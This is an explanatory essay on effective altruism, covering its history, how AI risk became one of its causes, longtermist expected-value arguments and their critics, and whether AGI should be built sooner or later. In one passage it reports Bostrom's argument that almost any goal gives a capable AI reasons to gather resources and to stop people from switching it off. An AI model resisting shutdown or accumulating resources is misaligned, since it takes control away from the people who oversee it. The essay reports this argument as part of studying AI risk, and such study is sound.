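# Effective altruism in AI labs and the moral case for building AGI

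## What is effective altruism, and how did AI become one of its causes?

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement and research programme whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. It grew out of questions about charity, such as which organisations save the most lives for a given sum and how much a well-off person ought to give them. Over the past decade, a growing part of the movement has turned to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some members have also funded or joined companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

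People in the field call DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic frontier labs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as a non-profit in 2015. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Effective altruists went to work at all three because they believed that AI could do enormous good and enormous harm, according to the Fortune article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). Many of them wanted to help prevent the harm.

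### From a drowning child to a centre in Oxford

People usually trace effective altruism to *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), which the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. Singer starts from the premise that suffering and death from such causes are bad. He then argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter little compared with the child's life.

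Most readers accept the principle, which commits them to much more than they first realize. It applies regardless of distance, so a stranger in Bengal has the same claim to help as the child in the pond. It also applies when other people could help but don't. Singer concludes that we ought to give money to famine relief instead of spending it on new clothes we don't need, and that this is a duty, though most people see it as generosity.

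Singer also answers the objection that a person owes no more than £5 if £5 from everyone in the same position would be enough for the refugees. He replies that not everyone will give £5, so a person who gives more prevents suffering that would otherwise happen. Comparing an action's results with what would otherwise happen later became a standard tool of effective altruists, who call it counterfactual impact.

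In the essay, Singer said little about how to choose between charities. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit their jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP, in a report that The Standard carried in October 2026, that existing evaluators had looked at things like overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged a total of $21 million. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement.

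In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers (the name is roughly the number of hours in a working life). People in the Oxford group were now asking what to do with their lives as well as what to give. 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can needed a joint legal body before they could pay staff, and in early December seventeen people voted on its name. The shortlist of fifteen, which MacAskill (2014) reprints in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, included Rational Altruist Community and Effective Utilitarian Community. Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. The founders intended the Centre to have no public presence, and MacAskill thought the phrase "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on.

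Much larger sums came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, takes advice on its grants from Open Philanthropy, which began as a project inside GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

### How effective altruists compare causes

A donor who wants to do the most good must often choose between a safer option and one that is unlikely to succeed but could do much more good. Effective altruists compare such options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that one grant will certainly save 10 lives. Another, for the same money, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an epidemic that would kill 50,000 people, and otherwise achieves nothing. The epidemic grant has an expected value of 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 lives, compared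 with 10 for the safe grant. It is therefore the better choice by this measure, even though it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving nobody. If its chance of success were 1 in 10,000, its expected value would be 5 lives, and the safe grant would be the better choice.

Everything there depends on one probability, and for the projects least likely to succeed, nobody has a track record to estimate it from. Members differ on how far to follow the rule. In the movement's 2024 survey, respondents were generally comfortable supporting projects that were unlikely to succeed but would have a high impact if they did. On average, they were neutral about ignoring risk altogether when that raised the odds of achieving nothing.

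For whole problems, as opposed to single grants, the movement uses a test with three parts. Scale is the good that would come of solving the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve, and neglectedness is how little the problem receives already. One way to write the test is as a product in which the middle terms cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources ÷ extra dollar)

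The brackets stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness can make a large difference. An extra $1 million raises spending by 0.1 percent in a field that has $1 billion, and by 20 percent in a field that has $5 million. If the two fields were equal in scale and tractability, the money would do 200 times as much good in the smaller one.

Effective altruists are supposed to apply this test without loyalty to any cause, a rule they call cause neutrality. By this rule, a donor who started out funding malaria nets should switch if they find a better use for the money.

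### How AI passed the test

The case for treating AI as a cause came from outside the charity world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He came to believe that such a system would by default have no reason to spare humanity. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well, and the readers who gathered around them, largely on the forum LessWrong, became known as the rationalist community.

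Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, worked on similar questions at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In 2002 he had defined an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) explained at length why AI might be such a risk. He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not care about people. He also argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, so even a machine with a trivial aim could be lethal without malice. Yudkowsky had made much of this case before, but Bostrom defined the risk, placed it among other possible catastrophes and published the argument with an academic press. He also had a direct tie to effective altruism, because Ord worked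 at his institute.

AI scored very high on scale, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from being born. It also scored high on neglectedness, because few people were working on the problem. Tractability was, and still is, the weak point. Researchers can count deaths in villages with and without bed nets, but they cannot run a trial to measure how much a year of alignment research lowers the chance of extinction. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, grants that randomised trials cannot answer such questions, and replies that the scientific method also includes theoretical models and careful argument. That is a fair account of science, but it also shows how far this reasoning had moved from the evidence that GiveWell asks of a charity. The probability in the AI calculation is somebody's judgement, and in the epidemic example a tenfold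 error was enough to reverse the ranking.

Some members still found the argument strong enough, most famously Karnofsky. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and declined to recommend it to donors. By 2016 he had announced that he had changed his mind about risks from AI, and Open Philanthropy made them a priority. In 2017, by MacAskill's figures, it spent $43 million on those risks, or 15 percent of the total, while still spending $118 million on global health and development.

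### Utilitarians, longtermists and rationalists

On MacAskill's account, effective altruism is a project that people of many moral views can join. Outsiders often equate it with utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally, because both are impartial and both maximise. MacAskill separates the two. Effective altruism, as he defines it, makes no claim about how much anyone must sacrifice, does not permit every means to a good end, and leaves room for people who value equality or think that things other than well-being matter.

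He says he designed the definition partly to be useful to people with different moral views, so it is better evidence of what the movement permits than of what its members think. The shortlist of names included "Effective Utilitarian Community". In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 52.8 percent leaned towards utilitarianism, and 56.5 percent saw effective altruism as a duty or obligation more than an opportunity.

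Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that it is the dominant priority in many choices. Singer argued that distance in space does not weaken a moral claim, and longtermists argue the same about distance in time, so they tend to rank existential risk as their top concern. Many effective altruists disagree. Respondents to the 2024 survey clustered into two groups, for and against, on whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. Average agreement was slightly lower than in 2022.

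People don't have to be longtermists to worry about AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems within ten years can worry about people who are alive now. Still, respondents who agreed with the statement about the long-term future tended to give AI a higher priority.

The rationalists differ from effective altruists in their aims. They started from an interest in forming accurate beliefs, which a person can pursue without caring about charity, and a GiveWell donor may never have visited LessWrong. But the two groups share many members and believe that preventing human extinction should be a top priority, according to AFP's report in The Standard. The name's history also involves both groups. Readers of *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* pointed out that Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in 2007, and that the wiki of SL4, a futurist mailing list, had a page called EffectiveAltruism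 in January 2003. When the Centre for Effective Altruism later asked leading figures to endorse its definition, both Singer and Nate Soares of MIRI did so.

### Who effective altruists are, and what they support

*What is effective altruism?*, the movement's own introduction, says the movement reaches tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. Participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor. Participation grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, according to the centre's *Building sustainable momentum*.

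The most detailed information about who effective altruists are comes from a survey that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs every few years. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. As Forlini reports, 68.8 percent were men, 75 percent were white, the average age was 32.4 and 70 percent leaned left. Nearly 30 percent of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. A quarter were vegan. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, because no list of its members exists, and the survey team suspects that less committed people answer less often.

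That bias matters when interpreting respondents' views on causes. About 70 percent rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. AI was the top priority for 35 percent and global health for 30 percent. In 2017, 41 percent named extreme poverty as their top cause and only 16 percent named AI, but the question has since changed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The people most involved in the movement would give 38.9 percent of its resources to longtermist causes, which focus on the long-term future. Less engaged respondents would give those causes 29.7 percent and present-day human needs 45.8 percent. Support for animal welfare has also risen steadily, and it now ranks among the leading causes. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, at least half of respondents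 wanted significant resources for even the least popular cause on the list.

Funding has shifted in a similar way, but more slowly. One observer's 2022 tally, *Historical EA funding data*, found $2.6 billion in public grants since 2012, about 63 percent of it for global health. Basnak (2025), who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on effective giving and careers, said the movement's increasing focus on global catastrophic risks made things harder for groups working on global health. The most recent breakdown is Moore (2026), *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo for Giving What We Can. The figures are rough, and Moore used Claude to help sort the grants.

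| Cause | All money moved | Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | about 50% | about 35% | about 70% |
| Global catastrophic risks | about 30% | about 50% | about 10% |
| Animal welfare | about 10% | about 10% | about 5% |
| Climate change | about 5% | not listed | about 10% |

Catastrophic risks include pandemics as well as AI, so the share for AI alone must be smaller than the figure in the second row. The share of all the money that goes to catastrophic risks rose from about 20 percent in 2024, but among donors other than Coefficient Giving it fell by about half. The recent growth in this funding therefore came from Coefficient Giving, a very large grantmaker, while most of the money that other donors give through these organisations still goes to global health.

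## How do possible future lives enter the argument?

A disaster that killed everyone would end about eight billion lives. Longtermists think those deaths would be only a small part of the loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, even if it took centuries, but the second would leave no one to have descendants. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, although it would kill only 1 percent more of the population.

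Philosophers who followed Parfit built an argument on this comparison. Its three premises are that future people count for as much as people alive today, that there could be very many of them, and that people living now can affect whether those future people exist or how well they live.

### The three premises

The first premise extends Singer's point about distance from space to time. It rules out pure time preference, the economists' term for giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Even at a rate of 1 percent a year, one death today matters as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. Many philosophers find that hard to defend. Mogensen, in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?*, considers one defence, that people may favour their close relatives and so may give each generation less weight than the one before. He answers some of Parfit's objections to this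 idea but also finds limits to it.

People often confuse the first premise with a more controversial claim. Someone can agree that people who will live in 2500 matter as much as we do and still deny that it would be a loss if nobody lived then. The argument about extinction needs both claims.

The third premise is hard to meet because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Longtermists therefore look for changes that would last. Extinction is the clearest example, since nobody could reverse it. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, list several ways AI could have such effects. It could make extinction or a lesser global catastrophe more or less likely, help a totalitarian regime last for an extremely long time, or speed up the science that eliminates disease. The same advances in biology could make dangerous pathogens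 easier to engineer. Clarke and Whittlestone think it is far from clear whether AI's long-term effects will be good or bad overall.

### Counting the lives

The best-known estimate of how many people there could be comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). He then supposes that an advanced civilisation surrounds each star with a planet-sized computer that runs on the star's energy. Such a computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second by one published estimate. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Dividing the total computing power by the needs of one brain gives the number of simulated people who could live at the same time:

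10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per person = 10³⁸ people

If each simulated person lives for about a century, that makes 10³⁸ lives per century. The calculation assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences and that somebody could build the computers to run it, which exist only as outlines in the technical literature. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. His two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand trillion, but he says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

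Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the lives that humanity loses by settling space later than it could. Later writers more often use the phrase for the loss that extinction would cause, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about whether humanity ever settles space than about how soon it does.

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he showed that the argument does not depend on humanity settling other stars. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Nick Beckstead reached a similar conclusion in his doctoral thesis that year, starting from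 broader moral assumptions than Bostrom's. He argued that doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory matters most.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, set out a range of scenarios, which they take from work by Toby Newberry:

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
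| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future lives depends mostly on how much probability a person gives to the largest and most exotic scenarios. A 50 percent chance that humanity has no future only halves the estimate, but even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives, far more than all Earth-only scenarios combined. Greaves and MacAskill reply that there is no known scientific obstacle to settling space or to digital minds, and that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen.

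### What a one-in-a-million cut is worth

Greaves and MacAskill use these numbers to defend strong longtermism. In their version, the most important feature of our choices today is their effect on the far future, meaning everything after roughly the next 100 years. They apply the claim to what they consider the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person chooses. In those decisions, they argue, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and produces most of its benefits then. The claim is comparative, and they do not say that the benefits available in the near future are small.

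Their measure of what money can achieve in the near future is malaria nets, which saved a life for about $4,000 by GiveWell's 2020 estimate. Suppose that a government has $1 billion and could use it to lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. (Nobody knows what such a cut would cost, so the price is only for illustration.)

| Use of $1 billion | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
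| Malaria nets | 250,000 |
| Cut in extinction risk, counting only people alive now | 8,000 |
| Cut in extinction risk, with 10¹⁴ future lives | 100 million |
| Cut in extinction risk, with 10³⁶ future lives | 10³⁰ |

If only living people count, the nets save about 30 times as many lives as the cut in risk. With the low estimate of future lives, the cut in risk does 400 times as much good as the nets, and even a cut of one in 400 million would match them. With the high estimate, almost any imaginable cut would do more good than the nets.

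Whether the argument needs future lives also depends on the price. If the same cut cost less than $32 million, it would be more cost-effective than the nets even if we counted only people alive today.

### What if the danger never passes?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count equally and that the right choice has the highest expected value, but he still thinks the calculations are often wrong. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he points out that people who give astronomical value to preventing extinction also tend to think extinction is quite likely. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100. Thorstad argues that, contrary to intuition, a higher risk often makes prevention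 less valuable.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, has two quantities. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again. The expected value of the future, V, is therefore:

V = (1 − r) × (v + V), so V = v(1 − r)/r

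With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving brings v plus the value of everything afterwards, and v + V works out at v/r. The action is therefore worth:

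fr × v/r = fv

The risk r has cancelled out. Cutting a higher risk by the same fraction removes more danger, but a higher risk also shortens humanity's expected future, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 percent or from 2 percent to 1 percent, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

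The pessimists' case is even weaker if we compare cuts of the same absolute size, such as one percentage point, which a defender might consider fairer. The value of a cut is then its size multiplied by v/r, so the same cut is worth 100 times as much at a risk of 0.2 percent per century as at 20 percent.

In the earlier example, with 10¹⁰ lives per century and a constant risk of 20 percent per century, a one-in-a-million cut saves 50,000 lives in expectation, compared with 100 million under the low estimate. The government would then do five times as much good by spending the $1 billion on nets. The low estimate is so much higher because it assumed that humanity would last for 10,000 centuries. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the chance of lasting even 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000.

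Thorstad also tries assumptions that are more generous to longtermists. If each century is worth more than the last because the population grows, then preventing extinction is worth more too. Suppose value grows with the square of the number of centuries, which is already optimistic. A 10 percent reduction in this century's risk is then worth 49,950v if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 4.5v if it is 20 percent. He also considers lowering the risk in every future century by 10 percent, which is worth five-ninths of v if the starting risk is 20 percent and there is no growth.

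The assumption that does rescue the argument is that the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. On this view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself and has not yet learned to control it, but if it survives the next few centuries the risk will fall to a very low level. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, almost all the value of reducing this century's risk comes from the chance of reaching the safe period:

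f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (value of the safe future)

The product of f and r is again the rise in the chance of surviving this century. The next term is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. The value of the safe future follows the same formula as V, with the low later risk in place of r, so at 0.01 percent per century it is worth almost 10,000v. With a risk of 20 percent during the dangerous period, a 10 percent reduction in this century's risk has the following values:

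| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Under constant risk, the same action would be worth 0.1v. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01 percent, it is worth 1,600 times as much, and the one-in-a-million cut is again worth about 80 million lives. But the danger has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of a year. The first person should spend a lot to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

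Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will become wise enough for the risk to fall this far. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how much safer it would make us. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, built an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. He also objects that it assumes societies allocate their resources optimally. Others expect settling other planets to make humanity safer. That would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A Mars colony would help much less against a superintelligent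 machine or an engineered plague.

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the other risks. Thorstad leaves this reason aside because it would need a paper of its own. This is a large omission when the question is whether to build AGI, because many longtermists think that AI, the technology they fear most, could also make later centuries safe.

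In a second paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting three common mistakes brings the value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates. One mistake, found in Bostrom's billion-year example, is to measure an action by how much it raises humanity's chance of surviving the whole future. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average less than about 1 in 540,000 per century, far below Ord's one in six.

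Longtermists have replied that nobody knows the long-run risk of extinction, and that this uncertainty helps their case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. The post adds that a constant risk might be much lower than the 0.1 percent a year used by the economist Nicholas Stern. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Humanity's expected survival time is 1,000 years if the risk is 0.1 percent a year, and 10,000 years if it is 0.01 percent. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, most of which comes from the lower risk estimate.

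The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Someone who gives a 10 percent probability to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 percent, should value the action at about 16v, which is 160 times its value under constant risk alone. Thorstad's doubts about the hypothesis therefore lower the value of preventing extinction, but they would have to be very strong to reduce it to an ordinary level. His models do show that longtermists need more than the possibility of trillions of future people. They also need some reason to think that later centuries will be much safer than this one.

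### Tiny probabilities

A rule that always favours the highest expected value sets no minimum probability, so if a 10 percent chance of an enormous future is enough to justify an action, a chance of one in a trillion can be too, provided the future is large enough. A 0.01 percent chance of settling the Milky Way gives 10³² expected lives. On that figure, a $100 donation that lowered extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would save 10¹² lives in expectation, while the same $100 spent on bed nets would save 0.025. Nobody could detect such a small change in risk or check whether the donor was right.

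Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value this far "fanaticism." Their usual example is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives. You don't believe him, but if he names a large enough number, even a minuscule chance that he is honest gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it.

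In *Summary*, Thornley sets out two replies from Greaves and MacAskill. One is that refusing such gambles also has strange consequences. Suppose you can certainly save 1,000 lives, and somebody offers you a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 instead. Most people would accept. They would probably also accept a second trade that multiplies the lives by ten and again cuts the chance of success by a hundredth. After 2,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade was the first bad one, although each seemed clearly worth making.

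The other reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny. It isn't considered fanatical to wear a seat belt on a journey where the chance of a fatal crash is very small. A one-in-six risk of catastrophe is certainly large enough to act on, but the decision to act depends on how much the action changes the risk. A government or a large foundation might change it by an amount most people would take seriously, while a single donor or researcher usually changes it by very little. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to the argument, unlike their other controversial assumptions.

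### Not knowing which way an action points

The arithmetic also assumes that we can tell whether an action makes the distant future better or worse, and often we can't. A doctor who saves a child may have saved the ancestor of a great scientist or of a dictator. These two possibilities cancel out because the doctor has no more reason to expect one than the other.

Deciding what to fund is harder when there are real reasons on both sides. For example, research into deflecting asteroids could help prevent an impact that destroys humanity, but Thorstad notes that leading pessimists, including Ord, oppose it. They think the bigger danger is that people could use the same technology to send an asteroid towards the Earth. Funding AI research can have a similar problem if work meant to make a system safer also makes it more capable.

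Greaves and MacAskill's main answer is to concentrate on outcomes that would last once they had happened. We cannot trace most consequences over a thousand years, but we know that if humanity goes extinct, it will stay extinct. This answers the worry that the effects of any action fade away. It helps less when a donor doesn't know whether a particular grant makes extinction more or less likely. Suppose the donor knows only that the grant's effect on the risk lies between a one-in-a-million fall and a one-in-a-million rise. Multiplying that range by 10¹⁴ lives gives anything from 100 million lives saved to 100 million lost, so the donor has no reason to prefer the grant to malaria nets.

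The same question applies to the nets, because they also affect later centuries. Greaves and MacAskill leave these effects out of their comparison. They allow that nets could be the best way to improve the far future, but think this unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if what is best for people now were also best for people in a million years.

### People who may never exist

Some people would reject the argument even if every number in it were certain. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so none of them is worse off. A related and very common belief, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, is that we ought not to create miserable lives but have no duty to create happy ones.

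Bostrom argued that a person-affecting utilitarian would still object to extinction because it would cut short the lives of everyone alive, by about 40 years each on average. This would be a terrible loss, but Bostrom thought it comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one very important cause among several. His answer changes if people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, because delaying that technology would then harm them too.

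Greaves and MacAskill answer that the case for strong longtermism need not depend on the value of extra lives. In Southan's (2022) summary, it can rest on making future people better off, given that a large and roughly fixed number of them will exist anyway. For example, someone who sees no value in adding happy people to the world can still want to prevent a lasting dictatorship so that the people who do exist are free.

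That helps with many moral views, but not with a strict person-affecting one. Any policy large enough to shape the distant future will also change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people will be alive. The people born under the dictatorship would not have existed without it, and unless their lives are not worth living, it is hard to say that the dictatorship made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

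The problem matters particularly for the question of duty. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to do what would be best when enough is at stake, because other moral considerations, such as special duties to family, then give way. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* uses the non-identity problem to challenge that step. Heikkinen also challenges it, arguing that many people do not think small benefits to a large number can add up to outweigh a great loss to one person. On such a view, a child who will die of malaria without help may have a stronger claim than any number of future people who would each gain only a minute chance of a better life.

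## Does the argument favour building AGI sooner or later?

If extinction would be as bad as longtermists believe, people should be slow to build a machine that might cause it. But AGI might also save a great many lives, and people it could have saved would die during any delay. Whether that is a reason to hurry depends partly on how much safer a delay would make AGI, and partly on whose lives count.

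### What AGI might do for people

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the best-known version of the positive case, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that it would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

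Amodei reasons that major discoveries, which come about once a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks more talent could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year, since cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

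Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is less confident about poverty, because economic growth also depends on governments and problems such as corruption. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20 percent a year, which would take sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to roughly China's current level in ten years. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy.

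The heads of the other two labs have made similar claims. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that triumphs such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, perhaps in about a decade.

All three run companies that would profit from AGI, and their predictions are much stronger than the evidence for them. Amodei admits he used no rigorous method and that most of his details will probably be wrong. His best evidence is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. It worked much better than the physics models that researchers had spent decades designing. But AlphaFold is a specialised tool, and curing a patient takes much more work than predicting a protein's shape.

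Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI are nearly impossible to verify today because they concern a vague and distant future. This criticism is a little unfair to Amodei, who defines the system he has in mind and sets a deadline counted from its arrival, but nobody can test his prediction until somebody builds the system. He also takes the dangers seriously. In January 2026 he published a sequel about them, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his worry that governments, companies and the public greatly underestimate what could go wrong.

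### Why a longtermist would usually wait

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* puts safety ahead of speed, because extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay loses only a small part of it. Speed still matters a great deal by his estimates. Each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential lives, or more than ten trillion if we count only biological humans, so hardly any charity could do as much good as bringing the date forward by one second.

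A short calculation shows how much safer a delay has to make us. Suppose that the value of the future accrues evenly over T years and ends at a fixed date. A delay of d years then loses a share d/T of that value. If humanity's chance of survival is p without the delay, and the delay raises it by Δ, waiting is better when:

(p + Δ) × (1 − d/T) > p

For a short delay to be worthwhile, Δ, the reduction in extinction risk, therefore has to be larger than about p × d/T. Since p is at most 1, a reduction of more than about d/T is enough.

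For a delay of ten years and a future of a billion years, d/T is 1 in 100 million, or a millionth of one percentage point. Anyone who thinks that ten more years of safety research would lower the risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point should wait. A cut of one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom gives almost the same figure. He points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

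The rule assumes that waiting only postpones the benefits, but another catastrophe could happen in the meantime. If the risk of extinction from everything other than AGI is 0.1 percent a year, ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, a million times the break-even figure above. If AGI would protect us from those other dangers, even a longtermist has a reason to want it soon.

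*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these two risks against each other. In the model, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.1 percent, they should launch once another year would improve their chances by less than 0.1 percent, even if AGI still has a several percent chance of killing everyone. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The result depends on whether AGI would make later centuries safe, a question Thorstad left aside.

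Toby Ord (2024) raises a different problem for people who want to speed things up. *On the value of advancing progress* considers what would happen if all progress suddenly moved forward by a year. Suppose the quality of life is due to rise from 1 today to 100 in a thousand years, when humanity ends. If something outside our control, such as an exploding star, causes the end, its date stays the same. People then skip a year worth 1 and gain an extra year worth about 100. But if humanity destroys itself with a technology it invents, faster progress also brings that invention forward by a year, so people skip the year worth 1 and gain nothing.

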